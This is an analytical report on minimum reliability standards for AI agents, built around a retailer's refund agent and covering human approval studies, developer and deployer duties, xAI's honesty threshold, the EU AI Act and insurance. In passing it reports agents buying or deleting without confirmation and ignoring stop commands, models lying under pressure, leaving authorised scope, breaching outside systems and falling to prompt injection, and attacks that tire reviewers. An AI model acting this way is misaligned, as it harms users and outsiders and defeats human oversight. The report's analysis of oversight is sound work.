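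Reports from ordinary use suggest that people also stop reviewing on purpose. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and the files they work on, and finds that failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users accepted that risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 of the 105, the request gave the user too little information. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains.

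As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, says repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. Both explanations could be true of different users.

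Watching an agent works better for programming than for refunds. A programmer can interrupt an agent halfway through rewriting a file and restore the old version. A refund agent pays within seconds, so a clerk can stop a payment only if the retailer delays it.

### What helps reviewers find errors

Reviewers do better when they can see what an action will lead to. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way that the request didn't reveal. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv" and asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only somebody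 who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests denied | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
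| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out no effect. The hardest cases were those in which the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the full log and 7 of 30 with the consequence screen.

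With the last screen, volunteers caught about 76% of the unsafe requests. That would cut an agent's error rate from 10% to 2.4%, within the retailer's limit. But the volunteers also denied 14.2% of the harmless requests. At that rate, clerks would reject nearly 1,300 of the agent's 9,000 correct decisions a month. A rejected decision should therefore go to another clerk, who decides the request afresh. This takes time, but the customer doesn't lose a refund because of the first clerk's mistake. Both rates would probably be lower in real work, because the volunteers found something wrong with every second request and so had more reason to be suspicious than clerks would.

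Asking for approval less often may also make an agent safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who has already approved 300 routine requests is more likely to approve a malicious action than one who gets only five requests.

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that reducing the number of approval requests isn't enough by itself. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. Another wrote rules in advance, such as "never" for deleting things or "ask" for spending money, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. Yet the second group let through about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with about 40% for the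 first. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then mostly approved the agent's requests. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't refute the argument about fatigue. But the retailer can't assume that a clerk who sees fewer refunds will judge them better.

Better tools can make reviewers too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when they reviewed long records of an agent's actions. An interface designed to help them navigate the records made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

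*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes working practices that might keep reviewers attentive, including deliberate friction, moving people between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. The retailer could make a clerk enter a decision before the screen shows the agent's. This would remove most of the temptation to agree with the agent, but also much of the time saved by using it, so it would make more sense for the 500 large refunds than for all 10,000 requests.

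Clerks should see the order record and the customer's own words as well as the agent's summary, because a dishonest customer who can influence the summary can influence the clerk through it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Actions that never reach the reviewer

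Even a perfect reviewer can't catch an action that the agent never submits for review. OpenAI's Operator, for example, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues cite Geoffrey Fowler's February 2025 Washington Post article about the case, whose headline gives the price as $31 for a dozen eggs. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

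If only a share r of the errors reach the reviewer, the remaining error rate is p(1 − rc). Suppose the agent gets 10% of requests wrong (p = 0.1) and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see (c = 0.8). If 90% of the errors reach them, the rate falls to 2.8%, which is still within the retailer's limit. If only half reach them, it falls to 6%.

The instruction to the inbox agent was only text for the model to read, so the approval step was no more reliable than the model. The retailer should build the step into the payment software, which would refuse any refund that lacks a required approval. The approval should apply only to the exact payment the clerk saw. Otherwise, the agent could pay $450 after a clerk approved $45. Hossain and colleagues recommend another check whenever the details change after the review.

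### When approval counts as a guarantee

An organisation can rely on human approval only if it knows roughly what share of errors its reviewers catch under normal working conditions. The retailer can measure this by adding wrong proposals to the clerks' ordinary queue and using software to block those payments even if a clerk approves them. If the agent's error rate is 10%, clerks have to catch at least 70% of its errors. If they catch 78 out of 100 planted errors, the retailer can be 95% confident that they meet this requirement.

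The planted errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a $4,000 refund for a kettle is much easier to spot than a misread rule about gift cards. Some of these errors should appear late in a shift, when clerks are tired. The retailer should also count how many correct proposals the clerks reject. Clerks can't catch errors that the evidence doesn't reveal, such as a payment based on a lie about the kettle.

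Approval is more promising for rare actions with serious consequences, because the reviewer can spend much longer on each one. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although the company's own model classified them. Anthropic argues for automated checks but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer who has to approve one database deletion a month can check which database it affects and whether a recent backup exists. The engineer can also make a mistake, so approval should supplement the delay and the separate backup.

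If reviewers have no real chance of finding an error, their approval only shifts the blame to them. Suppose a manager expects a clerk to approve a refund every 15 seconds from a screen that shows only a name and an amount. The clerk can't check the order, so the error rate stays close to the agent's own. When a wrong refund comes to light, the clerk's approval is in the log, even though the manager chose the pace and the screen. A retailer that works this way should treat its agent as unattended and require it to meet the 3% limit on its own.

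## Dividing the duties between developers, deployers and users

Companies can end up responsible for failures they had no way to prevent. A duty only helps if whoever has it can find out about the failure and act to prevent it, so duties should be divided according to what each party knows and controls.

### Who can know and control what

IMDA describes a long supply chain, from the companies that develop models, platforms and tools to the deployer and its end users, and notes that one organisation may have several of these roles. Minimum standards need only distinguish between developers, deployers, users and affected third parties.

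The developer knows how the model was trained and can run it on thousands of test tasks. It can measure how often the model gives in to a customer who claims to have a manager's approval, but it doesn't know the retailer's rule on gift cards. The retailer knows that rule and what a wrong refund costs, and decides what the agent may do. But it can't inspect the training and may not notice when the developer changes the model.

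Only the user can say what an unclear instruction means. A customer who writes "cancel it" may mean one kettle or the whole order. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. A customer of the retailer may look at his own orders, so while the agent is serving him, it should have database access only to those orders.

Affected third parties usually learn about the agent only after it has harmed them, so somebody else has to set limits on their behalf.

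| Party | Knows best | Controls | Minimum it should set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves across many tasks | Training, model versions, built-in limits | The common minimum, and which uses it advises against |
| Deployer | Its own rules and data, and the cost of each failure | Permissions, caps, review, the decision to launch | The application minimum |
| User | What he wants done | His instructions | Stricter limits for his own task, such as "ask me before spending over $50" |
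| Affected third party | The harm it suffers | Almost nothing | None, so the law and the other parties have to protect it |

Deployers and users should be able to tighten the limits that protect other people, but not loosen them. The retailer may raise its agent's payment cap from $500 to $1,000, since it is risking its own money, but it shouldn't be able to let the agent enter another company's systems.

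In IMDA's framework, the deploying organisation stays accountable for what its agents do. This is reasonable because the deployer makes the final decision to launch, but it can be accountable without knowing how the model behaves. The deployer also has to divide the work among its own staff. IMDA's example is PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft reports. One person is accountable for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds the system and handles model changes, and the people who use the drafts check them.

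### xAI's limit on lying

One developer has published a numerical limit for releasing its models. In August 2025, xAI (2025) made deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on a benchmark called MASK. (The company makes the Grok models and changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).)

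MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers in a neutral setting. In one test, the testers give the model the role of a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask the same question without the role. If the model answers yes to the tourist and no to the testers, they count the first answer as a lie.

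Six days after the date on the framework, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), a report on the model and its test results. It gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, far above the limit. xAI said the result raised no serious concerns because the model was for coding agents and it didn't expect wide use as a general assistant. The framework had no exception for coding agents. The explanation is also weak because a coding agent can do a lot of damage by claiming to have run a test when it hasn't.

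xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports 49% and 46% for two configurations of a later model, just inside the limit. MASK has 1,000 questions, so if we treat them as a sample, the 49% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The result doesn't establish that the true rate was below 50%.

MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. The AI Lab Watch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that this has almost nothing to do with the risk xAI was using MASK to manage, which is losing control of a model. A model with hidden aims could score well by behaving honestly until people trusted it. The post adds that a 50% rate of lying would be far too high even if the test were relevant, partly because the answers that aren't lies include evasions and refusals. Grok 2, an older model, lied in 63% of cases and gave honest answers in only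 14%.

The objection about hidden aims is convincing for catastrophic risks, but a retailer has more ordinary worries. A refund agent instructed to keep customers happy is in much the same position as the zoo's marketing assistant, so the retailer can learn something from its MASK score. But the limit itself doesn't help a company that tolerates 3% wrong decisions.

xAI (2025) kept the limit when it revised the framework in December. The version in force since 30 June 2026 no longer has it. xAI (2026) gives no numerical threshold at all and says that its decisions reflect "risk tiers", safety margins and an overall judgement of the evidence.

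The scores have improved, but the test has changed too. xAI reports 27% for Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.9% on a version that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. That correction seems fair, since a model playing a zoo employee may not be deceiving anyone, but it means nobody can compare the 1.9% with the old limit. The previous model, Grok 4.5, did slightly better on the same version, scoring 0.67%.

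xAI's customers now have no number to hold it to, though dropping a bad limit isn't necessarily a loss. Developers commonly lack measurable limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it tolerates. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only what developers have written down, and their practice may be better or worse. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use among the twelve would score 54%. Much of the gap therefore isn't due to the difficulty of the problem.

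### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The developer was the right party to make this decision. A model that leaves its scope once in 5,000 tasks would probably get through the retailer's test of 2,200 requests without the problem appearing. A developer can run far more tasks than that, and it can stop the release for every customer at once. If developers also published how often a model left its scope, and in what kinds of task, deployers could compare it with the models already on sale.

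That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in their security tests had broken into outside organisations' systems. METR investigated the OpenAI case in August, and Anadolu Agency described the Anthropic case in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incidents are good evidence that scope belongs in the common minimum, because the organisations hadn't agreed to take part in any test and couldn't have protected themselves by buying a different product. They are poor evidence of how often a refund agent would act outside its scope, since these agents were doing hacking exercises. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, which suggests that a developer needs software to enforce an agent's scope during testing as well as after release.

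### Settings that customers cannot switch off

A developer can build part of the common minimum into its product. Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, includes what it calls "baseline non-configurable capabilities", such as filters for offensive language and sexually explicit prompts. Customers can't see or edit these protections. Customers decide the rest, including which jobs the agent does, how much it may improvise and when it hands over to a person. Rob Katz, who co-leads the company's responsible AI team, calls this a shared responsibility.

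xAI did something similar with Grok Code Fast 1 by placing a fixed safety message before every conversation. Customers could add restrictions of their own, but the safety message took precedence over their instructions. This is a sensible arrangement for rules that protect outsiders, because a careless deployer can't remove them.

A fixed setting works better when the developer enforces it with a limit in ordinary software than with text in a prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an audit in which the model cooperated with misuse in 18% of agent scenarios, and in 32% when the deployer's standing instructions encouraged the misuse. xAI attributes this vulnerability to the model becoming better at following such instructions.

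Invisible settings can also cause failures that the deployer can't explain. Suppose a customer returning underwear describes what is wrong with it, and the filter for sexual content blocks her message. The retailer sees only that the agent didn't help her. The retailer could test for such cases before launch, but it would have to guess what the filter blocks. Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, because people who know exactly how a filter works can get around it. But developers could still tell deployers what kinds of content their filters block and mark every blocked message in the deployer's log.

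A fixed setting may also conflict with one of the deployer's duties. Salesforce says it keeps interaction data for at most 30 days, which is good for customers' privacy. But a retailer that audits its refunds every three months would find about two-thirds of the conversations gone, so it would need its own record of what the agent did.

### What a deployer should ask the developer

The retailer should first find out how reliable the agent is on each type of task. For refunds, it needs separate results for simple returns, gift cards and partly used discounts, and the number of cases behind each result. The developer may not have these figures for the retailer's own policy, in which case the retailer at least knows that it has to measure them itself.

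Every result should come with its test conditions. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists the model's dishonesty rate on MASK as 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off. A deployer that switched reasoning off to save money would have pushed the rate above xAI's old limit. Developers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that its earlier refusal results came from English prompts only, although the test was supposed to cover several languages. The retailer should therefore ask which model version, settings, languages and tools each test used, and who graded the answers.

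Developers often disclose known failures in their documents. xAI states in its model card for Grok 4.20 that it didn't design the model for high-risk uses, such as autonomous decisions in finance or medicine, without human oversight and expert validation. The same card shows that prompt injection succeeded in 33% of attempts on AgentDojo. A buyer that looked only at capability scores would miss both the limit on intended use and the prompt injection result.

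The deployer also needs notice before the model changes. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against the two configurations of Grok 4.1 only 5% and 1% of the time, compared with 33% for the later model. xAI gives no reason for the increase, and the test conditions may have differed. But dishonesty fell between the same two models, so a deployer can't assume that an update that improves one property leaves the others unchanged. If the retailer's supplier replaced one model with the other without notice, the retailer's test results would no longer apply to the agent it was running.

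Finally, the contract should specify what happens if the developer breaks its promises. IMDA advises deployers to consider terms on security, performance guarantees and data protection and, if there are gaps, to reassess whether the project is within their risk tolerance. If an unannounced change raised the refund agent's failure rate from 3% to 5%, the retailer would lose another $12,000 a month, and a credit for one month's fee might cover very little of that.

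Developers can fairly refuse to give an unlimited guarantee, because the retailer writes the refund policy and can change it at any time. A reasonable compromise is to make the developer responsible for what it controls, such as the accuracy of its test results and notice of changes, and the retailer responsible for its own policy and permissions.

Small customers may have to accept standard terms, but they can still follow IMDA's advice to choose another product or give the agent less to do. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, by default allows outside vendors' agents to act only on those vendors' own platforms, because the vendors may not have tested what happens when their agents act on other systems.

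### A requirement for the refund agent

The retailer can put all of this on one page. It chooses the notice periods and contract terms below, and derives the other figures from its tolerance for error and its tests.

| Subject | Requirement | Evidence or enforcement | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Requests in English, for orders from the past year, up to $500; a clerk handles the rest | Software checks the date and amount; staff test the handover | Customer service |
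| Wrong decisions | At most 3% of requests, with wrong refusals at most 1% | 2,200 random recent requests, with at most 52 wrong decisions and at most 14 wrong refusals among them | Customer service |
| Repeated errors | At most 50 wrong decisions from one cause before staff notice | Somebody checks recent decisions every three hours, day and night | Customer service |
| Payment data | At most one disclosure in ten years on average, affecting one customer | No permission to read card numbers; 300 filter tests and 360 test conversations without a failure; outside review | Security |
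| Payments | At most $500 per order and $20,000 a day; 24-hour delay; a clerk approves refunds over $200 | Payment software refuses anything else | Engineering |
| Dishonest customers | No attempt gets past the payment limits | Testers try to cheat the agent and report their results separately | Security |
| Stopping and records | Staff can cut off payments within a minute; the log shows every action and its authority | A drill before launch | Engineering |
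| Truthful reports | The agent never tells a customer that it has paid when the log shows otherwise | A program compares messages with the log | Engineering |
| Information | Results by type of request, test conditions, known failures | Written statement before the contract | Developer |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice; the old version stays available for 60 days | Contract; the retailer repeats its tests before switching | Developer and customer service |
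| Remedies | Compensation for losses from unannounced changes or false test results; the right to leave without penalty | Contract | Developer |

The limit of 14 wrong refusals is strict because an agent exactly at the 1% limit would make 22 on average and have less than a 5% chance of passing. The retailer would replace "customer service", "security" and "engineering" with the names of three people, each with the power to delay the launch. Otherwise, if a test fails, the retailer will probably launch anyway to meet a deadline.

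### Leaving everything to the deployer

A developer might say that its model is a general tool, like a delivery van, and that only the deployer knows what it is for. By this argument, the deployer should set every limit because it chooses the job, sets the permissions and keeps the savings.

But a deployer can't choose sensible limits for failures it doesn't know about. Leaving the whole job to deployers would also duplicate a lot of work. If 1,000 companies each spent 100 hours testing whether the same model obeys instructions hidden in an email, they would spend 100,000 hours on something the developer could mostly do once.

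Competition makes this worse. A retailer that pays for tests, filters and outside reviews has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and customers can't see the difference until the rival leaks their data. The careful retailer may therefore lose business. People who never dealt with either company can't influence them by shopping elsewhere.

The developer can reply that contracts solve the information problem, and that payment caps and database permissions work whatever the model does. This is a good answer for a bank that can refuse to sign until it sees the test results, but a weaker one for a shop with 100 refund requests a month, which has no bargaining power and perhaps no engineer. It also doesn't help outsiders, who aren't party to the contract.

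### Leaving everything to the developer

Deployers can argue instead that developers should carry more of the duties. There are few developers of leading models and many deployers, so developers are easier to monitor. Developers also understand the models better, and when they fix a fault in a model, they fix it for everyone who uses it.

Developers don't know enough about each use. A developer that had to set one limit for all customers would be tempted to set it for the most dangerous use. Requiring a person to confirm every payment makes sense for a company that wires $2 million at a time, but it would remove much of the saving from using an agent for refunds. Salesforce warns about agents so constrained that they only apologise for not being able to answer. Such agents also harm customers who are owed money.

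A deployer with no duties would have little reason to take precautions that only it can take, such as removing the agent's access to card numbers.

Developers' record is another reason not to rely on them alone. xAI exceeded its only numerical limit on dishonesty within a week and later dropped it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and xAI. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, which could allow standards to fall across the industry without any one company appearing to lower its own.

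Deployers can reply that developers could sell different versions for different jobs, such as a refund version with sensible caps already in place. This would help small shops a great deal, and the developer could test the refund version much more thoroughly than any shop could. But the developer would still have to ask each shop what a wrong refund costs, which systems the agent can reach and how many errors the shop will accept.

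## What laws, standards and insurers require

The retailer itself chose every figure in its requirement. An outside body could set a limit for the company, as traffic law does for speed. It could instead prescribe a process, such as testing or record-keeping, or require the company to choose a limit and defend it. Most outside rules for AI agents prescribe processes. The European Union also requires some companies to choose limits, but only for certain uses.

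### Which agents the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's rules for AI systems and for the models inside them cover agents. How strict those rules are depends mainly on what the agent is for.

The EU AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which most AI systems are not. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* divides high-risk systems into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

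An agent that adjusts insulin doses would probably be high-risk, but one that suggests films would not. The refund agent is also outside the high-risk rules, because Annex III doesn't list refunds. If the retailer sold to Europeans, it would have to tell them they were dealing with AI, as the law has required since 2 August 2026. But the high-risk rules wouldn't govern how many refunds the agent got wrong. The agent would probably become high-risk if the retailer also had it score customers' credit before offering them instalments.

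The classification follows the agent's intended purpose, so it can miss a severe failure unrelated to that purpose. Disclosing payment data is the worst thing the refund agent could do, but that possibility doesn't make the agent high-risk. EU data protection law would still apply to the disclosure.

Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, having a person involved wouldn't change a system's classification, and linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose would count as a single system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. An employer therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by having one agent read job applications and another rank them, with a manager signing the result.

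The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* says that systems already in service before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore launch a hiring agent in November 2027 and stay outside the rules for years, unless replacing the agent's model counts as a significant change.

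### What the Act requires of high-risk agents

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's text, requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

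Article 9 doesn't specify who makes this judgement or how much risk is acceptable. The provider runs the risk management system, so it has to judge first, and an authority may disagree later. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the phrase using HSE's principle that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, so that providers would know when they may stop adding precautions.

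A literal reading could be stricter, because a precaution can be technically feasible at any price. Suppose adding a second model to a hiring agent would prevent one more wrong rejection a year but triple the agent's cost. The provider could probably refuse to add it under HSE's principle, but a literal reading could require it because it is technically feasible. However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce, which favours the milder reading.

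Article 9 comes closest to a numerical standard in its testing requirement. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A limit of 52 wrong decisions in 2,200 requests would be one such threshold. The provider must choose the threshold itself and be ready to explain why, for example, 3% suits the purpose and 1% would be unnecessary.

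The European Commission's page on *Article 15* adds that a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, so a deployer will get at least one figure, though it comes from the developer. A bank that buys a credit-scoring agent might learn that it is 96% accurate on the developer's test loans, but would still have to find out how accurate it is for the bank's own applicants. The Commission must encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods. Until developers use them, a bank can't safely assume that an agent with a declared accuracy of 96% is better than one with 94%.

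Deployers have duties of their own, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that input data they control suit the system's purpose;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk;
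- keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

Article 26 sets a minimum of six months for keeping records, but it doesn't require a deployer to measure what share of an agent's errors its reviewers catch. Reviewers missed many errors in the experiments on human approval, so a deployer could appoint trained people with full authority and still have weak oversight. Banks and other financial institutions have a simpler monitoring duty, which they fulfil by following the governance rules in EU financial services law.

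### The missing European standards

Technical standards could fill in some of what the Act leaves open. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the original April 2025 deadline and then the extended August 2025 one. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

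One standard, EN 18286, is now ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and it became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, as BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains. A quality management system sets out how a company organises its work, such as who approves a change and who keeps the test results. Such a system is useful, but a company that follows one can still sell an agent that makes too many mistakes.

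The other standards are still in development. They may well specify how to measure accuracy, which would make developers' figures easier to compare. They seem less likely to set a single pass mark, because it would have to suit both a hiring agent and one that helps run a power grid.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States and Singapore

Early in 2026, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* names three lines of work: helping industry develop standards for agents, supporting open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and researching agents' security and identity. NIST can't require companies to follow its advice.

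The work on identity has gone furthest. After receiving more than 600 responses to a concept paper, NIST published ten principles on 27 October 2026 in a post titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. If PocketOS had followed these principles, the token its coding agent found would have worked only for managing web domains, and the agent probably wouldn't have had access to it.

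Organisations are supposed to apply the principles according to the risk of what their agent does. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully satisfy all ten principles, and it plans a detailed practice guide. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov also reports that a separate concept paper adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. This guidance could help the retailer protect payment data, but it isn't designed for deciding how many wrong refunds to accept.

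Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asks NIST for separate reliability guidance for healthcare, finance, customer service and software engineering, modelled on the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. It also proposes 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for autonomous work in areas such as critical infrastructure. That range would be a poor guide for the retailer, because at 99.9% the refund agent could make only ten wrong decisions a month, a twentieth as many as the clerks make.

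PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, treats hallucinations (false statements that a model generates) as a compliance risk in its 2026 oversight report. FINRA also advises firms to establish procedures for agents that may act beyond the user's intended scope. A broker could follow this advice by writing down which trades its agent may place and having software block the rest. The broker would still have to decide how many bad trades to tolerate among those it allows.

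The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The retailer isn't a party to the accord, and no court can enforce it. At most, the auditors may give deployers better information about the models they buy.

Singapore's framework is voluntary too. IMDA issued it in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The update adds the use of other companies' agents to the factors that make failure more likely. It also separates the duties of companies that supply a platform from those of companies that build a product on it. The distinction matters to the retailer if its agent's seller rents the platform from another firm, because a fault in the platform may be outside the seller's control. In that case, IMDA's advice on contracts applies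 to both suppliers.

The update also suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. Both measures are useful, but neither has an obvious pass mark. If clerks approve $400 refunds in two seconds, they aren't reading them. If they override only 1% of refunds, the agent may be very good or the clerks may have stopped checking, and the retailer would have to plant errors to find out which.

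### Who pays when an agent is wrong

Under liability law, a court decides whether a company must pay for harm that has already happened. Companies take precautions because they expect such decisions.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a passenger he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$650 in damages.

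One small-claims decision can't establish that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' outputs, although Princeton University's filing says this case did, and PYMNTS writes that courts, regulators and insurers now agree on the point. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the decision, but its reasoning will probably persuade many of them. If a company could disown its chatbot, it could avoid responsibility for almost any statement by having software make it.

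The tribunal applied a test of reasonable care, which doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. A company that had tested its chatbot on a few hundred questions about fares and corrected the errors it found would have had a much better defence than one that hadn't. But if the refund agent wrongly refuses 1% of customers, each of them can still claim the refund that the retailer's terms promised, even if that rate is within the limit set for the agent.

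The Air Canada case was also about advice, because the passenger booked the flight himself, so it didn't settle who is liable when an agent acts. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent orders 5,000 kettles instead of 50. The supplier will say it received a valid order from the retailer's account, but the retailer will say nobody authorised it and may blame the developer.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in its search results falsely said a state attorney general was suing the company. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, the company says it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 as a result. A deployer would be wise to assume that it will have to answer to outsiders for what its agent does, and to use its contract with the developer to settle who ultimately pays.

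### How insurance could set a minimum

An insurer can charge more for a riskier agent, or refuse cover unless the agent meets certain conditions. Suppose a disclosure of payment data costs the retailer $500,000 and happens once every ten years on average. The expected cost is $50,000 a year, and an insurer that adds half for expenses and profit would charge $75,000. If the retailer removes the agent's access to card numbers and the rate falls to once every fifty years, the premium falls to $15,000. The $60,000 saved each year would far exceed the cost of removing the access, which might take an afternoon.

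An insurer could also check the limit by pooling data from its customers. The retailer would need thirty years without a disclosure to confirm its limit alone. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would see about 100 disclosures a year if they were all exactly at the limit, so it would notice within a year if the true rate were twice as high. The data would come from last year's models, but would still be better than anything the retailer could measure itself.

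Insurance is of little use for routine failures. Wrong decisions at the 3% limit cost the retailer a fairly predictable amount, about $18,000 a month, and an insurer would charge more than that to cover them.

None of this works unless the insurer knows about the agent and prices its risk. A report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent", which PYMNTS explains as exposure in conventional policies that insurers have largely not priced and often haven't noticed. AIUC sells insurance for AI, so it gains if companies and insurers worry about their existing policies. Some people in the industry say such warnings are overblown and serve to promote new products. Anthropic and OpenAI would also benefit from AI insurance, since worries about liability can put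 off their customers.

The exact share is therefore doubtful, but the problem exists wherever a policy neither includes nor excludes losses caused by AI agents. The retailer with a careful agent pays the same premium as a rival with a reckless one, and neither can be sure that the insurer will pay a claim.

### Exclusions and policies written for agents

Some insurers are ending the silence by excluding AI. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued new forms in January 2026 that an insurer can attach to a business's general liability policy. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of three of them:

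| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

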